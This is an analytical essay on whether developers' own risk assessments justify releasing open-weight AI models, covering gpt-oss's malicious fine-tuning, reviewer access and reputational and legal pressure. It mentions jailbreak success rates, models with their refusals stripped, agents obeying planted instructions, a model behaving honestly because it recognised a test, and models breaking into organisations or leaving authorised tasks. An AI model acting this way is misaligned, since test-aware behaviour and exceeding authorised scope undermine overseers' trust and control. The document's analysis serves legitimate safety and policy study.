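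Suppose 5% of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, 12% with the best existing open model, and 18% with the new model, or 25% if someone fine-tunes it first. The developer can truthfully report that its model adds 6 percentage points to what is already possible, while a critic who compares the fine-tuned model with a search engine can truthfully report that it makes beginners five times as likely to succeed.

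Some of these choices depend on company policy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its safety framework tracks and said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. There were reasonable arguments for the change, but it meant a model could pass the framework's tests however good it was at manipulating people.

Medical researchers write down their methods before they see any results, which makes it harder to adjust the methods to get the result they want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that AI developers likewise record their assumptions about an attacker before testing, including the attacker's skill, money and time. Developers often leave these assumptions unstated. A model can pass a test that assumes an untrained person working alone for a week and still be very useful to a small group of biology graduates with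 a year to work.

### Drug companies that test their own drugs

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and these trials tend to have more favourable results than others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

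The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Someone who checked only for careless methods would have missed the difference.

A review of drug trials suggests how a developer's risk assessment could be biased without anyone falsifying a result. Stephan Heres and colleagues reported in 2006 that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of 33 company-funded comparisons of newer antipsychotics. One company's trials could favour its drug over a competitor's, while the competitor's trials favoured the other. The doses and the choice of patients could explain much of this.

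Companies also choose what to publish. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative.

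Drug trials are an imperfect parallel for AI. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more good results without any bias. Lundh and colleagues could not say whether sponsorship made a difference to findings on side effects, the closest equivalent to a developer's risk assessment, because the evidence was too uncertain. A drug company that gets a bad result may also have nothing to sell, while an AI developer can still sell access to a model without releasing its weights. That should reduce the temptation to understate risk for a company like OpenAI, though not for one whose plans depend on open releases.

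In other ways, the problem is worse in AI. Turner could expose the missing trials because drug companies had to register them with the regulator and submit the results. In the United States, developers of open-weight models don't have to submit their tests to anyone before a release.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An outside auditor may not help if the company being audited hires it. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have a private firm measure their emissions, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment with this system, covering 473 factories, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

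About half the factories, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories emitted more particles than the law allowed, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. More truthful reporting also led the factories under this system to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

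The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also dealt with false reports of a quantity that a second engineer could measure again. No instrument can measure a model's danger to the public, so a second assessment would settle less. But most AI developers don't even pay an auditor; they assess their models themselves.

### What Meta tested in Llama 3

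Before it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta ran two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. In one, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them with hacking experience, tried to break into a practice system using only the internet. They then tried another system of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama. Beginners got through about a fifth more stages with the model, but Meta reported no statistically significant improvement for either group. The order may have favoured the model, since people had already had some practice before they used it.

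In the other study, pairs of people with little or moderate training had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs could use only the internet, and others could also use Llama 3. Specialists graded the plans, and Meta again found no significant uplift from the model. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 posed a low risk of helping anyone carry out such an attack.

That conclusion may well have been right, because Llama 3 was much weaker than today's open models. But "no significant uplift" can mean that the model doesn't help or that the study was too small to detect that it does. Suppose a model doubles beginners' chance of success from 10% to 20%. A study that compares two groups of 31 people would miss the difference about 80% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the study would need about 200 people in each group. A developer that wants a reassuring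 result therefore has little reason to recruit more people.

Developers tested how often Llama 3 and similar models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests are run on the model as released, while a determined attacker would modify it first. The researchers worked at OpenAI, and their paper describes how the company tried to avoid that mistake with gpt-oss.

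### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight model. In June he postponed it until later in the summer, saying the research team had discovered something unexpected. On 11 July he postponed it again for more safety tests and said he didn't know how long they would take. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

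The main safety test was malicious fine-tuning, in which OpenAI retrained its own model to be as harmful as possible. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models:

1. OpenAI rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it hardly ever refused.
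2. For biology, it trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. It also trained it on specialist questions, including laboratory instructions into which another model, o3, had inserted mistakes for it to find.
3. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 practice break-ins.

Removing the refusals didn't noticeably damage the model's other abilities. The biology training helped, as the table shows, but the model still struggled with practical laboratory problems.

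| Biology test | Human score for comparison | gpt-oss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% for experts | Above |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% on average | Above |
| Know-how that rarely appears in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above the first, below the second |
| ProtocolQA: finding mistakes in published laboratory methods | 42% for a typical expert | Below |
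| TroubleshootingBench: finding mistakes in unpublished methods | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

These results alone don't show whether the model is safe. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability is meaningful help for beginners, which a model could give without matching experts at everything. If matching experts on most of the tests is enough to reach that threshold, gpt-oss arguably reached it, but it clearly didn't if a model has to match them on every test.

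OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided that the retrained model hadn't reached the High threshold. Part of the argument was that the model scored below o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the threshold. But o3 was close to the threshold, and by the time of the release OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The hacking results were less ambiguous. The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level exercises, and no model completed a scenario in simulated company networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live system, but not one searching published code for flaws.

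Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model. Their training data contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. Attackers can build better tools after a release, and a year later Cairn helped attackers run other open models against real organisations.

### The models that arrived during the test

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add to what open models could already do. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1. The difference on SecureBio's tests was about 3 to 5 percentage points, according to Wallace and colleagues.

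Then two stronger Chinese models came out, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Moonshot published Kimi K2 the day Altman announced the second delay. OpenAI added both models to the comparison, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that gpt-oss "does not significantly advance the state of the art" on tests relevant to biological attacks.

Including the new models was correct, since an attacker in August could have used them. But their release during OpenAI's testing made it easier to conclude that gpt-oss was not an advance. If the company had finished in June, the same gpt-oss might have looked like one. The result also depends on a judgment about which small differences matter. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three competitors, even before retraining. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of biological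 capability.

OpenAI made one choice that worked against its own interest. It retrained gpt-oss and let it search the web, but didn't retrain the other open models and mostly tested them without web access. The comparison therefore understated how dangerous those models could become and made gpt-oss look worse beside them.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory mistakes, and it built TroubleshootingBench partly because published questions might already have been in the models' training data.

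One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it doesn't reflect real laboratory problems well. OpenAI refused, saying that no other test in its set measured the same skill. That was a fair reason, but ProtocolQA was also the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the experts, so the decision to keep it mattered a great deal. OpenAI also turned down a request to give the model several attempts at each step in every evaluation and use the best one. It expected this to add little, and the technique had made only a small difference when OpenAI tried it in the hacking exercises.

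METR (2025) published its own account of the review. OpenAI had limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI also excluded attackers with more resources than it had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result for others to build on. METR didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR's most important request was for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that the decision was "a holistic process" involving test results, likely attackers, safeguards and other considerations. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see many of gpt-oss's scores, but they can't tell how close the model came to those thresholds.

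METR had also agreed to let OpenAI approve its account before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI, which considered drafts confidential, had METR remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the research paper and the published version. The reference was in METR's discussion of the missing criteria.

METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it is more independent than Gujarat's old auditors in that respect. But OpenAI decided what METR could see, how long it had, which questions it could answer and what it could publish. A reviewer that wants access to the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. METR's review improved the test, but it couldn't be an independent opinion on the release.

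### Chinese models under American tests

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 was almost entirely about what the model could do. DeepSeek added safety tests to the revised version, which the journal Nature published that September. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said the filters on its own service made the model safer. It also warned that open models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks, because people who run them privately may leave out such filters.

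CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of the same month. With a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1 were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that someone else had planted in their work.

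DeepSeek had disclosed the weakness, so these findings don't show that it lied. But a reader who remembered only "moderate" would have been surprised by 94%. The American figure matters mainly for casual users, since capable attackers can remove the refusals from any open model.

CAISI also has interests of its own. It is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead. A government that wants its own companies to win has a reason to publicise a foreign model's faults. But CAISI did publish its tests and each model's scores, so other researchers can examine its work.

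Moonshot published a short safety evaluation with Kimi K2. The company used software to send the model harmful requests, some of them disguised, and compared its answers with those of other Chinese models. These tests measured how the released model behaved but not how it could behave after an attacker modified it.

Some of the most detailed public evidence about Kimi K2's biological abilities in 2025 came from OpenAI. OpenAI had a stake in the result, because the more capable Kimi looked, the less risk OpenAI's own gpt-oss appeared to add. When CAISI later evaluated a successor, Kimi K2 Thinking, it focused on general ability and censorship. It found that the model was the most capable from China at the time of its release, but less capable than the best American models. These government evaluations all came after the models were released, so they could not affect the decision to publish.

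### Meta's claim about Muse Spark Open

When Meta launched the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026, it promised that its safety reports would include the evaluation results, the reasons for each release and the shortcomings of its tests. It had tested Muse Spark both with and without its protections. Testing without protections is especially useful for open-weight models, because the unprotected version is closer to what a determined downloader will have.

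Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the evidence behind the launch and how the company made its decision. Meta produced a similar report for the closed Muse Spark 1.1. The company also disclosed that the original model often recognised it was in a test and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

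Meta announced on 15 October that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds its framework requires for release. It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". So people could download the weights before they could read the full case for publishing them, and any criticism of that case would come too late to change the decision.

Meta says in the announcement that extra safety training gave the model "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". This describes the model's behavior as released. The announcement doesn't mention an attempt to retrain the model for harm, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss fourteen months earlier, so it alone doesn't answer Wallace and colleagues' objection. This model and the closed models may also not have passed the same test, even if all of them met "the thresholds", because the earlier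 reports used Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework and the October announcement refers to a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Muse Spark Open was competing with Chinese models that had been out for months, so Meta could argue that releasing it added little risk. But similar scores on general tests don't establish that the models are equally useful for making a virus. A full report should include evidence on whether they are.

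### How much developers disclose

Surveys suggest that developers who publish their weights are not necessarily open about risk. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computing, risks and users. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, perhaps partly because the questions became stricter and new companies were added. IBM, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish weights, but IBM scored 95 and the other three scored far lower.

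The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven companies in July 2025. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for abilities that could contribute to large-scale disasters, such as biological attacks. All three keep the weights of their strongest models private. The companies in the survey that published the weights of their main models, including Meta and DeepSeek, disclosed less, even though published weights cannot be recalled.

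Missing details also make it hard to learn from the tests that developers do report. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material from the training data. Some researchers have found that this greatly reduces a model's knowledge of biological weapons, while OpenAI found that it made little difference to gpt-oss. It is hard to tell why these results differ, because developers often leave out of their model cards how much data they removed.

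### When a developer knows best

The strongest argument for trusting developers is that nobody else can test a model as well before its release. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it simulated an attacker with OpenAI's best training methods, specialist data that outsiders didn't have, and a computing budget few universities could match. An independent tester with less money and two weeks might easily have found less danger.

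Developers also publish results that are unfavorable to them. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, then reported that this hadn't noticeably weakened the model. Wallace and colleagues warned about the cumulative risk of a series of releases, which is an objection to the comparison that helped justify their own release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 after finding it unusually good at hacking.

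A developer's admission that its model is dangerous deserves more weight than its reassurance that the model is safe. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A neutral tester clears 95% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones, while a developer with a stake in releasing them clears 99% of the safe models and 40% of the dangerous ones. About 3% of the models the neutral tester clears are dangerous, compared with 9% of those the developer clears. But 94% of the developer's warnings are correct, compared with 82% of the neutral tester's.

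A developer's warning is less credible when the developer benefits from it. A company that wants to keep its weights private can use an alarming result to justify that choice, and critics suspected OpenAI of seeking attention with its warnings about GPT-2. Whether a finding goes against a company's interest therefore depends on what the company sells.

Knowing a model well doesn't help a developer much when tests can't establish whether it is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, and said it expected clear answers to become harder to get as models improved.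 The less the tests can establish, the more a release depends on how the people in charge interpret uncertain results, a kind of judgement that Babcock and Loewenstein's students got wrong without noticing.

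## Do public backlash and reputation restrain release?

Outsiders who can't check a developer's judgment before a release can still punish it afterwards if that judgment was bad. Customers can leave, researchers can refuse to work there, and politicians can summon its executives. A developer that expects this has a selfish reason to be careful, even if no law requires it.

Zuckerberg made a similar argument in September 2026, after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026), he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. He gave the example of Meta delaying its personal agent, Muse, by several months to improve safety.

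The argument that reputation restrains developers works for a product whose users know who made it. If an agent made by Meta misbehaves, its owner can blame Meta and stop using it. But someone defrauded by a criminal using a downloaded model was never the developer's customer, and may never find out which model it was.

### When a bad reputation costs enough to matter

Reputation disciplines an AI developer only when people see the harm and trace it to the developer's model, when those people include someone whose opinion the developer needs, and when the loss comes before the developer's next decision. A restaurant that poisons its customers meets the same conditions. The customers notice that they are ill, work out where they ate, and tell other people who might have gone there, so the restaurant loses money before it has served many more meals.

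If any of these conditions fails, the developer pays little or nothing, so the chance of a larger loss is the product of their probabilities. The table gives an invented example in which a scandal would cost a developer $1 billion. Each probability is the chance that a condition is met, given that those above it have been met.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 50% | 50% |
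| They trace it to the developer | 90% | 20% |
| People the developer depends on care enough to act | 50% | 50% |
| The loss comes before the next decision | 80% | 40% |
| All four happen | 18% | 2% |
| Expected cost to the developer | $180 million | $20 million |

Tracing the harm is the hardest part with open weights. Companies that publish them "have no idea how they're being used", according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. Third parties made these models and often renamed them, and a program built on one needn't mention the original developer. By contrast, parents who have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves could usually see which chatbot the child had been using.

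Investigators can sometimes identify the models used in an attack, as Unit 42 did with the Chinese models behind the attacks on 19 organisations in August and September 2026. But this hurts a developer only if its customers object. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60–90% less than American ones. A company that chose a model for its price has little reason to drop it because someone else used another copy to attack a different organisation.

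A model's skill at hacking, which both security teams and criminals want, can even improve its developer's reputation. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, boasted in October 2026 that the company's new open model beat Chinese ones in some areas, "including cyber".

### Galactica lost its demo but kept its weights

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents. Meta intended it to help researchers summarise their field and write technical articles, and anyone could try a demo on a public website. Users quickly got it to produce nonsense that sounded authoritative, including invented papers attributed to real scientists. Critics warned that it could flood science with convincing fakes. Meta took the demo down after three days.

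The backlash against Galactica was quick and effective. The mistakes were easy to see and appeared on Meta's own site, and the critics were scientists, whose respect Meta's researchers wanted. They persuaded Meta to withdraw the online demo, which was the only part of Galactica it could still control and the part that kept embarrassing the company. But Meta left the weights available for download.

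When Meta announced LLaMA three months after withdrawing the Galactica demo, it limited the weights to approved researchers and cited the danger of misuse. The backlash to Galactica may have contributed to that caution, but it's hard to say how long any such effect lasted. In July 2023, eight months after withdrawing the demo, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use.

South Korea's government temporarily removed DeepSeek's chatbot app from the country's app stores over claims that the app sent users' data to China without their consent, Straight Arrow News reports. The removal didn't affect copies of DeepSeek's models that people had already downloaded.

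### Who got the blame for GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, published a model called GPT-4chan in June 2022. He had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a message board on 4chan known for racism and extremism. He also let the model post on the board without telling other users it was a machine.

More than 300 technology experts signed a statement condemning what Kilcher had done. Hugging Face, where he had uploaded the weights, first restricted and then disabled access to them. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, joined the public discussion on the model's page, which he didn't normally do.

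Criticism worked here because Kilcher had announced the project in a video under his own name, so nobody needed to trace the posts. Someone else could have done the same thing anonymously. The criticism was also aimed mostly at Kilcher, with little of it at EleutherAI, although he couldn't have built GPT-4chan so cheaply without GPT-J. EleutherAI left GPT-J online and published a new family of models, Pythia, the following year.

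Hugging Face still seems to respond mainly to models that attract attention. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the site had removed one model that its maker marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed, and many were still there. Some of those models have legitimate uses, so removing them all wouldn't necessarily be right. The criticism was about how Hugging Face enforced its content policy, so the companies that had trained the original models could ignore it.

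### Senators and soldiers

Some of Meta's critics have had much more power than Kilcher's. On 6 June 2023, the leaders of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak. They worried that people would use the model for fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed these risks before releasing the weights.

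Meta released Llama 2 six weeks after the senators' letter, on far more permissive terms. It had given the chatbot version safety training, which the original LLaMA lacked, but it had probably started that work before the letter arrived. The senators could question and embarrass Meta, but they couldn't stop the release without a law, and Congress didn't pass one.

The Chinese military's reported use of LLaMA looked even worse for Meta, as an American company. In November 2024, news reports described a paper in which Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutes, said they had adapted a version of the first LLaMA to gather and process military intelligence. Meta replied that the use broke its rules, and that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

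The American government cared about this use, and outsiders could trace it because the researchers had named the model. But the reports came 20 months after LLaMA leaked. By then Meta had released Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, so the bad publicity couldn't have affected those decisions.

The backlash doesn't seem to have affected the next release either. Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and in December it published Llama 3.3. Meta had probably been preparing the defence announcement for some time, but it gave the company a way to reassure Washington without restricting its releases.

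Criticism from a former insider had no obvious effect in 2026. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president for civil rights until March 2025, replied to Zuckerberg's August essay three days after it appeared. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026) complained that Meta had weakened its rules on hate speech and didn't hold its open models even to the weaker rules. Meta published Muse Spark Open two months later. It said it had given the model extra safety training, but didn't say that criticism had prompted this.

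### Complaints about withholding

Developers also get criticised for keeping models closed, as when academics ridiculed OpenAI for withholding GPT-2. Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026 worried programmers who had built projects on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*, which called the change "a significant loss for the developer community".

According to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, Llama had won Meta the goodwill of developers, and Zuckerberg "swung back" in August by publishing Muse Glimmer and promising to release Muse Spark's weights. The complaints may have encouraged him, but he had already said in April that the Muse family would include open models, and Kimi K3 had since given him a commercial reason to release them sooner.

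User backlash had a clearer effect on Stability AI, which relaxed a safeguard in response. After the company filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, many users complained that the new version was worse at drawing people. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, trained with a looser filter that still excluded most adult images.

Closed developers came under pressure again in July 2026, when Hugging Face complained that their models had refused to help it analyse the attack on its systems. Nvidia cited the attack when it set up a security alliance with 36 other companies to share open models and tools. The members did not include Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

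The open-weights letter put similar pressure on companies that hadn't signed it. Google and OpenAI weren't among the first 25 signatories on 24 July. Three days later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, called Anthropic the only major lab that hadn't signed, and pointed out that Anthropic had made the same case in June when the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. Amodei then published a statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models. The pressure affected these companies' public statements more than their releases, since none of them published its best weights as a result.

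People who want a release are better placed to object than people it might hurt. A programmer who relied on Llama knows what Meta took away, but someone who will be defrauded because of a release doesn't know that yet and so has no reason to object. Many of the experts who could speak for those victims also benefit from open weights. NDTV cites an August 2026 study which found that, of the year's research papers that used a single family of models, 44% used open ones. Some of these researchers criticise releases anyway, but they would lose something if developers stopped releasing weights.

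### Do investors punish open releases?

A company that needs to raise money must care what investors think. The closest thing to a broad test is *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, in which the economist Daniel Björkegren (2026) studied how financial markets moved around 47 model releases (23 open, 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025. For each kind of release, he estimated the average daily movement from 15 trading days before the announcement to 15 days after it, then added these up. He adjusted for the general trend and for overlapping effects from releases close together.

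His main results concern the yield on US government bonds, the annual return investors get for lending to the government. The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The rise around open releases was less certain, and he couldn't distinguish it from the ordinary trend in some of his checks.

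These results provide almost no evidence about whether investors discipline developers. A rise in government bond yields doesn't make Meta lose customers or its chief executive lose his job. It also isn't clear that a rise reflects investors' disapproval. Björkegren suggests that open releases might lead more companies to borrow and invest, make investors expect faster growth, or make them think a catastrophe is more likely. He also warns that something else may have moved the markets on those dates.

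Share prices would be better evidence, but Björkegren's results for them are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Meta, Nvidia and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the whole period he studied, the difference for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was close to zero. He also combined the releases of many developers, including private ones such as Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no share price.

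A model's release can lower the share price of a company that had no part in it. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek published R1, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value because investors worried that companies might need fewer expensive chips. Nvidia hadn't released the model, and the loss was unrelated to the model's safety.

A proper test of whether investors restrain a developer would need to compare its own share price after releases that experts had called dangerous with its price after releases that nobody had criticised. Even if the releases called dangerous lowered the price, Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta would let him continue making them.

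### The 2026 delays

News coverage from 2026 seems to contain no case of public criticism stopping, delaying or reversing an open-weight release. Such a case could have gone unreported, because a company that expects criticism can quietly drop its plans.

Developers sometimes delayed release for other reasons. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 after its own tests. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Mistral announced Large 4 in early October and planned from the start to let security experts and governments test a less restricted version before publishing the weights. Mistral published them on 29 October, two days later than planned. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports the company's claim that the testing had improved the model's performance.

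Reputation may influence how developers present a release more than whether they release a model at all. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026 and then explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It promised to test its models, release them in stages and choose "the most open option the evidence supports". After this public promise, the company would look bad if it published a model without testing it, but it still decides for itself what the evidence supports.

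Closed developers held back more visibly. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Amodei acknowledged that the delays were costly.

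Both companies had spent months answering for incidents in which their own models broke into other organisations. The public knew who the victims were and which company was responsible, and the publicity came while the companies were still preparing their next models. These circumstances fit the conditions under which reputation can restrain release. They don't prove that reputation caused the delays, since both companies said they were acting for safety and also had to consider what governments might do.

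### Harms that reputation reaches

Reputational pressure works best against a developer whose own product does something embarrassing soon after launch, as Galactica did when it invented papers. It can also affect someone who modifies a model and publicises the result, as Kilcher did. It works poorly against anonymous fraud, secret military use and images that offenders make offline. It also doesn't address harm that builds up over many releases, because no single developer caused all of it.

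Everyone would notice a pandemic that began with a model's help, and investigators would try very hard to find its source. If they traced it to the model, the developer might not survive. But by then the weights would have been public for months or years, and a company that thinks such a disaster very unlikely won't give up much income today to protect its reputation.

Reputation can restrain developers in more cases when outside investigators trace problems to specific models. The Stanford report on Stable Diffusion's training data named one version of the model, and Runway later withdrew that version from Hugging Face.

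## Do liability, customers and the developer's own exposure give reason enough for caution?

A court can make a developer pay for harm even if its reputation survives, and customers can leave without any public outcry. In September 2026 the heads of Meta and Nvidia argued that these two pressures already give AI companies enough reason to be careful. The people who run the companies would also suffer in a disaster, which might restrain them even if nobody sued. If all this is true, a developer's conflict of interest over its weights matters much less, because the developer would protect the public out of self-interest.

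### What Zuckerberg and Huang argued

In a post on X on 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that labs already have reason enough for caution. He wrote that they "face significant liability if their models cause harm", and that any lab that neglects alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) will fall behind. Each lab can also hire outside evaluators or delay a product without waiting for its competitors.

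Huang spoke the same day at Dreamforce, a conference in San Francisco. Earlier in the same keynote, Amodei had argued for slowing down, according to Stanciuc's *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). Huang replied that "the market forces are already there" and that the industry needs no new laws, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*. He thinks companies should run as fast as they can but pause whenever they feel they have lost control. He regards safety as an engineering problem, and Zuckerberg said he agreed, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That week Huang also addressed a summit convened by King Charles. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*, quotes his advice to "just hold it back" if a product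 is unfinished.

There are good arguments for this view. A company knows its model better than a regulator, who has to guess which precautions the model needs. If the company expects to pay for harm, it will look for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. And if it ignores a warning from its own staff, lawyers can obtain the emails and read them to a jury.

The sums can also be large. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle lawsuits by US states alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

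But $18 billion is little more than a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Meta had earned money from the apps for many years before it settled. The states also knew exactly who ran Instagram, which made their case easier than that of someone hurt by a criminal using a downloaded model.

### Suing over what a stranger did

Suppose a criminal downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. To win a negligence case against the developer in the United States, the hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage.

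Causation is hard to prove. The hospital has to show that the attack wouldn't have happened without the release, and the developer can reply that the attacker would have used another open model. That may be true, and if so, making the developer pay would achieve little. But if five developers have published equivalent models, each can make the same argument, and none of them pays for the harm the five releases caused together.

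The hospital also has to show that the developer's conduct was closely enough connected to the damage. Courts often decide that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the connection, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel clerk who gives a stranger a guest's key can't avoid blame just because the stranger committed the theft.

A developer whose own tests had shown that its model could carry out such attacks would look a lot like the clerk. This gives developers a reason not to test, because a worrying result can become evidence against them. A developer that ran no tests wouldn't necessarily be safer, though, since a court could consider that negligent in itself.

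The US Supreme Court has been reluctant to hold companies liable for their customers' crimes. In 2023 it unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use its service. Two years later it unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided traffickers. Both cases were about helping someone commit a crime, which is harder to prove than negligence, so they don't settle the hospital's case.

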